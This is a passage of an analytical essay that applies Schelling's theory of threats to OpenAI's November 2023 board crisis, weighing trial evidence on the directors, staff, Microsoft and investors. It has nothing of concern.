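Someone who can't credibly threaten to cause a disaster may still be able to make a threat by creating a risk of one. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a person in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll drown us both", he is hard to believe. If he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even if he doesn't want it to, so his companion has a reason to row. Schelling thought that some threats of nuclear war worked this way, because a crisis could lead through accident or misjudgement to a war that neither government would choose.

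He also worked out how large the risk has to be. Suppose managers gain 1 if they defy the board and nothing happens, lose *X* if the company collapses, and get 0 if they comply. If the probability of collapse is *p*, defiance is worth (1 − *p*) − *pX* to them on average, which is negative when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *X*). If the managers would lose nine times as much in a collapse as they could gain by defiance, a risk of just over 10% is enough to deter them.

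Such a risk also harms the board much less than certain destruction. This example uses the invented figures again, with a transfer share of 0.9, and assumes that a company that obeys its board is worth 0. A 10% risk of collapse lowers the value of a failed confrontation from −4 to −4.33. The board loses 0.33 if the managers defy it and gains 4 if they comply, so the risk is worth taking if the managers comply more than about 8% of the time.

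However, a high transfer share also makes collapse less painful for the managers. If a rival would hire them all, *X* might be only 0.5, and the risk would have to exceed two in three to deter them. A failed confrontation would then be worth about −6.2, and the board would need to succeed more than a third of the time to justify the attempt. The more completely a company can move elsewhere, the worse the threat is for the mission and the less it deters the managers.

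The risk also has to come from something outside the board's control. If the directors only say they *might* end the company, Schelling would say they have kept the decision for themselves, and managers will guess that they would decide against it. Dismissing a chief executive does create such a risk, because nobody can be sure how many staff will follow him. OpenAI's directors created one on 17 November, apparently without intending to. But they could remove it by taking Altman back, so it put at least as much pressure on them as on his supporters.

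### Refusing to yield

A threat is conditional: if the managers do one thing, the board will do another. Toner's remark contained no demand, so it was not a threat to destroy OpenAI, though it is easy to mistake for one. She was refusing to treat the company's collapse as a reason to reverse a decision the board had already made. In November 2023 the executives, the lawyer and the staff made the conditional statements, all telling the board what would happen unless it gave way. No account describes a director telling managers to do something or see the company destroyed.

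Schelling distinguished more generally between a plain commitment, which fixes what a person will do, and a threat, which fixes how she will respond to someone else. A plain commitment is enough if she only wants to head off another's threat. If the other side knows that she will not change course, it gains nothing by threatening her and can only bring about a disaster that hurts them both.

A board that threatens to destroy its company needs the power to do so, and managers need some reason to believe that it will. The board also has to make clear what would satisfy it. Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will keep him safe. Managers who expect the board to end the company or dismiss them whatever they do have no reason to comply.

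A board that refuses to yield can simply stay where it is. Schelling compared this to a parked car blocking a road. The oncoming driver has to decide whether to crash. To force the parked car to move, he must be going too fast to stop, but still leave the other driver enough time to get out of the way. On this view, OpenAI's board had the easier task. It had already removed Altman, so his supporters had to make it change course.

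A board's willingness to let its company collapse gives it leverage only if the collapse would hurt the people opposing it. OpenAI's employees could carry on the same work at Microsoft, so they had much less to fear than employees with nowhere to go. The board's refusal to reinstate Altman was also less convincing because everyone knew the board could reverse itself at any time. Replacing Murati with Shear on the Sunday made Altman's return more awkward but did not rule it out.

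The directors also had to keep refusing and maintain a majority. Sutskever, one of the four directors left after the removals, had changed sides by that Monday. A commitment made in advance would have depended less on whether each director held firm over a weekend.

Toner's words gave the executives only limited evidence that the board would hold out. Schelling advises people facing a threat to show, before the other side commits itself, that it won't move them. Toner spoke in time to do this, because the staff letter quotes her and so must have come later. But the executives could not tell from her reply whether the directors would rather have the collapse than have Altman back, which was what they most needed to know.

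The calculation about transfer shares also applies to refusal. A board that chooses to end its company can try to limit the harm, for example by merging it into a developer it trusts, but one that waits for its staff to resign lets them decide where the capability goes. If nine-tenths of the capability would go to the unsupervised rival in the example, refusing is worth −7.3 to the mission and yielding is worth −4.

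A compromise makes refusal even harder to justify. Suppose the managers offer terms that restore some of the board's oversight, so that yielding is worth −2 instead of −4. Letting the company collapse is then better only if the transfer share is below one in seven. The 21 November agreement, which kept D'Angelo on the board and added two directors from outside OpenAI, was partly such a compromise.

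## Who believed that OpenAI's board would let the company fail?

For two years, outsiders had little more than press reports to judge what the directors would have done. Musk's lawsuit then produced Sutskever's deposition, private text messages, and a jury trial that opened in Oakland in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* lists Sutskever, Brockman and Bret Taylor among the witnesses, and jurors also heard from Altman, Nadella, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

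Murati came closest to saying that the board would let OpenAI fail. On the Sunday evening she texted Altman, "They don't care if everyone quits." Most of the others feared that the directors' poor handling of the dismissal would cause the company to collapse, but few seem to have thought the directors wanted that. The directors appear to have accepted a serious risk of collapse for about two days before they gave way.

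The texts are better evidence than the testimony of what people believed at the time, although their writers often had a practical aim in writing them. The witnesses testified under oath, but about two years or more after the events, and most of them had money or a reputation at stake.

### Sutskever's answer and his reversal

Of the four directors who removed Altman, Sutskever has given the plainest answer. In his deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had thought the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. The lawyer did not ask what those circumstances were. Sutskever and Toner agreed that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, but disagreed about whether the collapse they faced would be.

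Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman is poor evidence that he was willing to sacrifice OpenAI, because he doesn't seem to have foreseen that the employees' reaction could endanger it. He confirmed at the trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In the deposition he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". But he had expected that the several hundred employees would not "feel strongly either way".

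He changed sides once he saw the danger to the company. According to Calcalist's account of the hearing, he testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Observer reports that he called his reversal a "Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate last throw.

Sutskever had taken part in the board's calls that weekend, and he could have waited for the other three directors to give way if he had been sure they would. He is therefore the best-placed witness for the view that the board might have let OpenAI fail. But he may have feared only that the staff would leave while the directors were still arguing over terms, and nothing he is reported to have said shows which of these he feared.

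Sutskever also had a financial reason to want the company to survive. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* puts his stake at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. In his deposition, he denied that on the Saturday after Altman's dismissal he had worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it had been worth.

### What the other three directors wanted

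Toner's testimony about Murati is the best guide to what the directors had expected. They had made Murati interim chief executive partly because of complaints that she and Sutskever had brought them. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" after the removal. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In Toner's view, Murati had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision".

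This testimony shifts some of the blame onto Murati, so it calls for some caution. Still, the complaint that she was passive as interim chief executive makes sense only if the directors had been counting on her to hold OpenAI together, not if they were content to let it collapse.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner also objected that employees had been told there were only two options: Altman would return with a board he controlled, or OpenAI would be destroyed. If she thought at the time that this was a false choice, then her remark about the mission concerned an outcome she did not expect, which would have made it much easier to accept in principle.

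*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* summarises McCauley's testimony as a concern that Altman was not forthcoming enough for the board's unusual structure to work. That explains why she wanted a different chief executive, but not how much she would have given up to get one.

The evidence for D'Angelo's position is second-hand, from Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces trial exhibits in which Altman texted Murati on the Sunday morning that "adam is trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that the delay he wanted would not work. If Altman's account is accurate, D'Angelo was looking for a settlement two days before the board reached one.

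Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, said in 2024 that an independent review had found that the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that the investigating firm had not told the public what really happened, and that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair. Her complaint is fair, but Taylor's summary matches what the directors had said.

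### The talks with Anthropic

That first weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI into Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela had both left senior posts at OpenAI in 2020. The Information pointed out when the deposition became public that a merger could have put Dario in charge of OpenAI.

Sutskever gave the fullest account in his deposition. He said that Toner told the other directors on a board call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He placed the call probably on the Saturday and certainly before the Monday. A call with Anthropic's leaders followed, and he remembered both Amodeis and at least one other person taking part. He said Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it". He thought the other directors were "a lot more supportive",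 Toner most of all, though he could not say for certain that anyone had argued for the merger.

Accounts differ on who started the talks. Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute wrote that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger, but he did not go that far in the transcript. Toner replied on social media that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", and she disputed his memory of the other directors' views. Both could be right about the first contact, since D'Angelo, McCauley or somebody at Anthropic might have arranged the call, but they can't both be right about the directors' views. Sutskever was under oath and Toner was not, but he was recalling other people's attitudes, including hers.

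Shortly before asking about the merger, OpenAI's lawyer had questioned Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and about its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. The questions encouraged suspicion of Toner. It suited OpenAI to portray a hostile former director as close to a competitor, but these connections don't show that Toner proposed the merger.

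The talks lasted "extremely briefly", and Sutskever believed they ended because of obstacles Anthropic had raised, though he didn't know what these were. Marketing AI Institute thought they probably concerned the two companies' complex agreements with investors, which is a plausible guess. Arise's *Ex-OpenAI scientist says he spent year gathering evidence against Altman* reports that Sutskever again confirmed at the trial that the directors had explored a merger and that he had not been enthusiastic.

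So at least some directors were willing to consider ending OpenAI as an independent company. But a merger was meant to keep the technology and staff together, and directors content to let OpenAI fall apart would have had little reason to take the call. Anthropic's difficulties ended the talks, so nobody knows whether the board would have voted for a merger.

### What the board's conduct suggests

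Most of what the directors did that weekend looks like an attempt to keep OpenAI running. They appointed an interim chief executive and replaced her when she would not back their decision. They also talked to Altman about coming back. He complained to Murati on the Sunday that the directors had been saying "all weekend" that they wanted him, and that they had first approached him on the Saturday morning. He was writing to an ally in the middle of a fight, but *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) records his later testimony that he had calls with board members about returning. If his messages are accurate, within about a day the directors both invited Altman back and heard a proposal to hand OpenAI's leadership to his competitors, so they do not seem to have had a plan.

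The directors' actions on Sunday evening are the best evidence that they might have held out. They refused to let Altman join their meeting and told Murati that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night. In a statement, they called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati texted Nadella, "I'm not putting my name on this", which Field takes to be about that statement. The directors went ahead even though hundreds of employees were by then supporting Altman online, which gave them good reason to expect resignations.

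But the directors' willingness to risk OpenAI's collapse didn't mean they would let it happen. On the Tuesday, after staff had threatened in a letter to leave, the directors agreed to Altman's return, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. If the directors had preferred losing OpenAI to having Altman back, they could have done nothing and let the staff leave.

The directors may have given way partly because the agreement preserved some oversight of Altman, and the new board later formed a special committee to investigate his removal. A director could reasonably have refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday without such protections and agreed to it on Tuesday with them. In that case the refusal was a bargaining position, though one the directors had not prepared well for.

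### Murati and Altman

Murati's texts to Altman on the Sunday evening are the strongest evidence that an insider took seriously the danger that the board would let the company fail. She had just heard the directors explain "why you can't be ceo". When Altman asked whether the team should send its letter to the board, she answered, "It won't matter," and then wrote that the directors didn't care if everyone quit.

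Altman asked Murati if the directors wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to Anthropic, adding, "that's what team thinks". The suspicion had some basis, since the directors had probably spoken to Anthropic the day before. Murati replied, "Just not your hand on agi". In her view, the directors didn't want to destroy OpenAI but would rather lose its staff than leave Altman in control of AGI, in which case they would not need to bluff.

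She didn't hold this view for long, or didn't mean it literally. At 11:47 that night she told Altman she was "on board" with his proposal. Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". The most likely reason for the change is in the same exchange: "Ilya signed our petition".

Altman's messages show less clearly whether he expected the directors to give in or to let OpenAI die, because his plan made sense either way. He called it the "best shot to get company back and keep people". If it failed, he wrote, they would have "a new thing and the compute and the ip". Earlier that evening he had wondered whether Microsoft should buy OpenAI and whether this would "provide the governance the board wants". He seems to have thought that the directors wanted oversight and could still be offered some.

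At the trial, Altman and Murati talked mostly about how badly the board had handled Altman's dismissal. Altman said he had "poured the last years of my life" into OpenAI and was watching it be destroyed. He recalled telling the directors, when they dismissed him, that announcing it in a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'* quotes her as saying that the directors' handling had caused "complete and utter chaos".

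She was particularly afraid that researchers would leave for other companies. On the Monday she asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose people "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's new company, xAI. Rallying employees around Microsoft and Salesforce was a key part of her plan to keep the company together, according to her testimony as reported in Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*.

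Murati repeated her view at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. By then she had been under scrutiny for weeks for helping to bring about Altman's dismissal and then helping to undo it. Her account explains both actions, and it also fits what she wrote at the time.

### Microsoft and the investors

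Microsoft's senior managers looked for the cause of the dismissal in a personal quarrel. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) shows that on the Sunday morning Scott emailed Nadella and other executives his "best understanding", which was that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam". The published opening of the email does not mention a plan to halt or destroy anything.

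Scott's reaction on the Monday also suggests that Microsoft had expected the directors to give in. When Murati told him they were close to resigning, he asked, "For real this time?", evidently because he had heard this before.

Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about why Altman had been dismissed and that the board's handling was "sort of amateur city as far as I'm concerned". Both quotations come from The Slop's *The year-long case against Altman*, on a little-known website, so their wording is less certain than that of the exhibits. Someone in Nadella's position would have preferred to describe the board as incompetent, because Musk was also suing Microsoft, whose lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that nobody from the company had been in the room.

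Microsoft had less to fear from a collapse than OpenAI's own managers did. Zilis recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control and found it "terrifying". Nadella may have been reassuring customers and shareholders. But if he meant it, he thought Microsoft could carry on even if the directors let OpenAI fail, so he didn't need to work out whether they would.

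There is little evidence of what the other investors believed. Calcalist wrote that they "revolted", which shows that they expected to lose money, but not why. An investor who thought the directors were careless would press for Altman's return just as hard as one who thought they were ready to sacrifice the company.

### Were the staff bluffing?

The staff's letter quoted Toner's remark as an accusation, then threatened the board with mass resignation. The threat was at odds with the accusation, because directors who thought that OpenAI's destruction served the mission would not have minded a threat to bring it about. The letter could change the directors' minds only if they cared about keeping the company, so staff who hoped it would work must have thought the directors cared. Others may have signed because they had given up on the board and wanted somewhere else to work.

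News reports after the crisis said that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft. If so, their threat was partly a bluff as well. Signing carried little risk, especially once most colleagues had signed. Murati told Scott that nearly 500 people had signed, apparently before Nadella had confirmed to her in writing that Microsoft had jobs for everyone. Toner said on the 2024 podcast that people were very afraid to oppose Altman, which would mean that some signed to protect themselves. She had an obvious interest in discounting a letter that called for her resignation, but social pressure is likely in any company where nearly everyone signs.

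Altman himself treated the petition as a tool. Late on the Sunday he wrote to Murati that she and her colleagues "just need to get a petition of everyone saying they will quit and join". In the published exhibit, the message breaks off after the next words, "they don't even do". Too little of that sentence survives to show whether Altman was admitting that nobody would actually have to leave.

Employees who disliked Microsoft could still leave OpenAI. Murati told Nadella that the technical team was "being dragged in so many recruiting directions", and Altman testified that people had begun quitting soon after his dismissal. A researcher who would not have joined Microsoft might have accepted an offer from DeepMind that week. If employees were bluffing, it was more about joining Microsoft than about leaving OpenAI.

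A threat like this can also become real even though nobody wants to carry it out. Suppose an employee values working at an intact OpenAI at 10, working at Microsoft with most of her colleagues at 6, moving to Microsoft almost alone at 3, and staying at a nearly empty OpenAI at 2. She will stay if she expects her colleagues to stay, because 10 is better than 3, but leave if she expects them to leave, because 6 is better than 2. A letter with hundreds of signatures makes her more likely to expect her colleagues to leave, even those who signed without meaning it.

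The directors therefore couldn't dismiss the threat just because many signatories would have hated to carry it out. To judge it, they would have had to know what employees expected one another to do, and a few prominent departures could have changed those expectations within hours.

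## How did staff, Microsoft and investors take the option away?

By Monday night, while the directors argued over whether to take Altman back, OpenAI's staff had jobs waiting at Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres it depended on. The board could still let the company fail, but most of the work it supervised would then have continued elsewhere without the board's oversight.

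This is pre-emption, in which people who would lose from the destructive option remove it, or make it useless, before a board can use it. Some of it was deliberate. Within a day of Altman's dismissal, investors were discussing how to remove the directors. Nadella helped to vet their successors. But much of it, including most of the funding terms behind the October 2025 restructuring, was ordinary business that weakened the board as a side effect.

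### What Microsoft held before the crisis

OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, as Fortune (2023) reported that weekend, so a board that wanted to keep the company going without Altman needed Microsoft's help. The 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and let it place 20 of its own engineers inside the company, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Nadella accepted at the trial that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee.

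Microsoft also had a less visible right, which was effectively a veto over OpenAI's major decisions. The technology news site GeekWire went through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that listed "Major Decisions" needing investors' approval, including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Investors who had contributed a majority of the money had to agree, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

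The memo describes the 2019 deal, and OpenAI added entities and investors afterwards. But Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that the approval rights covered the 2025 restructuring, so Microsoft presumably had them in November 2023 too. Two of the four acts that could have destroyed the company therefore needed Microsoft's consent.

| Act | What the board would have run into |
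|---|---|
| Dissolving the company | Microsoft's veto |
| Merging it into a rival | Microsoft's veto, and the rival's own doubts |
| Halting its products | No known veto, but by Nadella's account Microsoft could go on serving them |
| Accepting mass resignation | No veto, but from Sunday night Microsoft had jobs for the staff |

The veto may help explain why the talks with Anthropic ended so quickly, though no witness has named it as one of the obstacles Anthropic raised. Toner said in her deposition that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Lopatto reported from the trial. But Microsoft would have had little reason to approve one that put a competitor's leaders in charge of its main AI supplier.

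These rights look much more like a customer protecting itself than an attempt to weaken a safety board. In April 2022 Nadella wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. (IBM had bought the operating system for its first personal computers from the young Microsoft, which then outgrew it.) He testified that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own researchers. A company that had made that choice would want to keep the technology if its partner failed. Large investors also commonly ask for a say over mergers and closures. Still, a veto over dissolution limits a board's power to end the company, whatever the reason for the veto.

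### Nadella's assurance to customers

During the crisis, Nadella said publicly that customers need not worry "if tomorrow OpenAI disappeared", because Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data (quoted in Windows Central).

If he was right, the directors could not stop the technology by closing OpenAI or halting its products. He was probably overstating it, because Microsoft's rights to the models didn't include the researchers who would build the next one, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI partly because it lacked an equivalent team. But Microsoft could have kept the existing models running for a while, which weakened any claim that OpenAI's collapse would take a dangerous product off the market.

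Nadella's remark was about customers, and he testified that continuity for them had been his priority, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its own products, so he had to say something like this whether or not he wanted to influence the board. Musk's lawyers read the remark as a boast about Microsoft's power over OpenAI, but it doesn't mention the directors, and the customer explanation is more natural.

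### The offer to hire everyone

Microsoft's job offer covered the staff, whom its licence did not. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on the Saturday morning that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, describing a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). Lawyers had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could use the company to "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

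Just before midnight on Sunday in California, after the board had chosen Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. He later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the whole team, and matching their pay and unvested shares, would cost roughly $25 billion. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though the real stakes must have varied enormously.

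Staff already had other places to go. By the Saturday, Altman and Brockman were pitching a start-up to investors, and the investor Vinod Khosla had said he might fund one. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI start-up Inflection, invited OpenAI's researchers to "come run with us".

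But a start-up would have had the people without the models or the data centres. Researchers who went to Salesforce, Inflection and other companies would have kept their skills but lost their team. Only Microsoft could reunite nearly the whole team and give it the technology it had built and the machines it had used, so Microsoft's offer raised the transfer share much more than the others did. In the worked example earlier, a transfer share that high makes giving in the better choice unless the new owner is hardly worse than the defiant company. Microsoft had a duty to its shareholders and no nonprofit board above it.

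Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". It also gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner has a reason to stress Microsoft's part, since it makes the board's defeat look less like the result of its own mistakes. But the order of events supports her. The directors were confident enough to appoint Shear before Nadella's announcement, and they gave way two days after it.

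Nadella described his motive differently, calling the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing" and saying the worst outcome would have been the staff joining Microsoft's competitors. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or working for Google or Musk's xAI. His account is believable because Microsoft had already invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and would have paid nearly twice that amount on top to employ people whose work it was already licensed to use.

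He also told the court that he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". This is hard to accept, because a standing offer of jobs for everyone made the employees much harder to control. The offer was probably meant mainly to keep talent away from competitors. But Microsoft was also working for Altman's return at the time, and its executives almost certainly knew the offer would help.

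### The staff letter

OpenAI's staff said in their letter, which DailyAI reproduced, that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. They said they would leave "imminently, unless all current board members resign". They also wanted the board to appoint two new lead directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman.

The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. Fortune (2023) reported an early count of more than 500 out of about 700 employees. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 out of about 770 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. By the end of the day the count was 747 out of 770, or 97% of the company, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. The Associated Press could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

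The staff put Toner's remark near the end of a list of complaints about the board's behavior, just after one about its replacement of Murati. The next sentence in the letter is "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." The staff presented her view of the mission as proof of incompetence, without arguing that it was wrong. They then responded to her view by telling the directors that the people doing the work would continue it at Microsoft.

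Before the letter, the directors could hope to keep the company and lose only some of Altman's closest allies. After it, they had to assume that most of the staff would leave if he did not come back. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Many of the signatories may not have wanted to go, as discussed above. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times on Monday that the board was prepared to test whether they would leave, but the directors settled before that happened.

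The letter openly asked for new directors, but not for an end to nonprofit control. It is less clear who organised it. Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it, though she did not name the firm. Altman had also suggested a petition to Murati on the Sunday. Both facts suggest that people with money or a job at stake saw how useful the letter could be against the board, though neither shows that the anger behind the 747 signatures was false.

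### The share sale that was due

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was preparing a tender offer in which investors would buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. A similar sale in April 2023 had valued the company at $29 billion, so employees' shares had nearly tripled in value on paper in about seven months.

The tender gave the staff a strong financial reason to oppose the board. Skeet wrote that OpenAI's employees "may be more profit-oriented" than the nonprofit board. She also described the tender as a source of much-needed cash for OpenAI, but in such a sale the money goes to the employees who sell their shares.

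The tender could have helped the board, because employees who expected a large payment had a lot to lose from a collapse. To keep them, the board could have promised that the sale would go ahead. Microsoft's plan to match unvested shares removed much of this reason to stay, since staff could expect to keep their wealth if they left. It is uncertain how many knew about the matching when they signed the letter, because it mentions only jobs.

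OpenAI had arranged the share sale before the dispute so employees could cash in their shares, and no evidence suggests that anyone designed it to constrain the board. The directors could have waited until the sale was over, but they dismissed Altman first, which gave nearly everyone in the company a personal reason to want him back.

### Talk of lawsuits

Investors began to work against the directors almost at once. Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO* quotes one person involved as saying, "Since the minute [Altman was sacked] this has been in the works." On the Saturday, investors discussed options including removing the nonprofit's board, and a leading investor was confident of managing it before the weekend ended.

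*More on the pressure for OpenAI's board to restore Sam Altman* (2023) quotes a Forbes report of a plan to make the board's position "untenable" through a revolt by senior researchers, a lawsuit from investors and the withholding of Microsoft's computing credits. This is the clearest evidence of an organised attempt to take the decision away from the directors. It comes from anonymous sources describing what some investors were considering, and no account shows that Microsoft ever cut off the computing power. But the directors could read the report, and they knew that OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers.

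The venture firms had little power of their own. Most had invested through the April tender, which gave them a share of future profits but, according to Fortune (2023), "limited leverage at the company and no actual control". They had also accepted in writing that the mission ranked above their returns. One person at a fund nevertheless said on the Monday that legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow", but did not say what form it would take. No investor had sued by the time the board settled.

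A lawsuit would have made it harder for the directors personally to hold out, since they faced months of legal work with nothing to gain financially. A court might also have ordered them to explain the dismissal in detail, which they had so far avoided. A lawsuit would not have changed where the staff or the models went.

The venture investors were in a worse position than Microsoft, and Microsoft's offer had weakened it further. They might have backed a start-up run by Altman, but they couldn't invest in him once he was a Microsoft employee, and their stakes in OpenAI could have become worthless. Beltran (2023) gave this as the reason they were fighting to reinstate him, so protecting their money was clearly a main motive. They meant to protect it by replacing the board, which made self-protection and an attack on the board largely the same thing in their case.

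### People who had been told almost nothing

The strongest defence of the staff and Microsoft is that the board left them to guess why it had fired Altman. Murati warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Toner testified that the board had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. Nadella said the public statement about candour "just didn't sort of suffice", because he was a major partner and could have been told what incidents lay behind it.

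Inside OpenAI, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said they would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. An explanation would have left the directors in place. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers had resigned on Friday night in reaction to the dismissal itself, before Microsoft had offered anything. Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees were promising to follow.

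Some employees had more at stake than a bonus. Fortune (2023) reported that Benioff extended his offer to those on American work visas. A person whose visa depends on her employer can't wait calmly to see whether the company survives. If she heard that a director thought destroying it was consistent with the mission, she would sensibly look for another job, even if she had no view about who should govern AI.

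This defence justifies the staff's decision to look for other jobs better than it justifies their demand that the board be removed. By Monday they were insisting that every director resign, and an explanation alone would no longer have satisfied them. The defence is weakest for the investors, because some were working to replace the board before anyone could know whether the directors would explain themselves. A fuller explanation on the Friday might well have reduced the number of signatures, but it would probably have done much less to calm people whose investments depended on Altman.

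### Choosing the next directors

The settlement left the board's legal powers intact but gave them to different people. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Smith of Microsoft, although Microsoft had no formal right to influence the choice. GeekWire identified most of the candidates when the court released a fuller version of the thread. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella objected to her and to William "Bing" Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

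Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Larry Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him "too risky", and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined later. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions, and Bret Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors made the appointments. Both points are formally right, but the outgoing directors were choosing under threat of losing the company, and Microsoft's offer was a large part of that threat. Taylor had been on investors' list of possible directors by the Sunday, according to Fortune (2023).

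One of Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed the maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". He may simply have wanted competent people after a badly handled dismissal. But if directors are chosen because they are unlikely to let the company blow up, managers won't expect them to use the destructive option. Of all the moves against the old board, this one has the most direct evidence of its purpose. It also did the most to make the threat unbelievable, and it required no change to OpenAI's documents.

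### Money that depended on restructuring

Fundraising put the next pressure on the board. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and the investment would reportedly turn into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, a project known internally as Watershed.

Earlier investors had been told to treat their money as something like a donation. Lenders are in a much stronger position, because a company has to repay its debts before its owners receive anything. If the board had refused to restructure, the company would have owed billions, and if the board had then let it fail, the lenders would have come ahead of the nonprofit. The new board had agreed to these terms, which were in effect a commitment device in the investors' favour because they made it expensive to keep the old structure.

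SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, attached a similar condition in 2025. GeekWire reports that a financing it led, codenamed Project Sakura, depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year. To get the money for computing power, the directors had a few months to agree on a new structure with everyone whose consent they needed.

Some evidence suggests that investors had the board's power in mind. Fortune (2025) wrote that they worried its "safety-above-all-else commitment" could lead to decisions that hurt their returns. During the crisis, Ibrahim Ajami, who ran venture investments at the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, said the chaos showed why it was "very difficult to underwrite these companies". Mubadala had not invested in OpenAI, but prospective investors had seen the same events.

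The financial motive was probably larger. In 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, dismissed the cap on returns as too high to be "terribly constraining", but by 2025 it mattered a great deal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their target returns. These targets grew by 20% a year from 2025, and profits beyond them were due to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's implied value was $500 billion when the restructuring closed. New investors at around that valuation would want ordinary shares with uncapped returns, even if they fully trusted the board.

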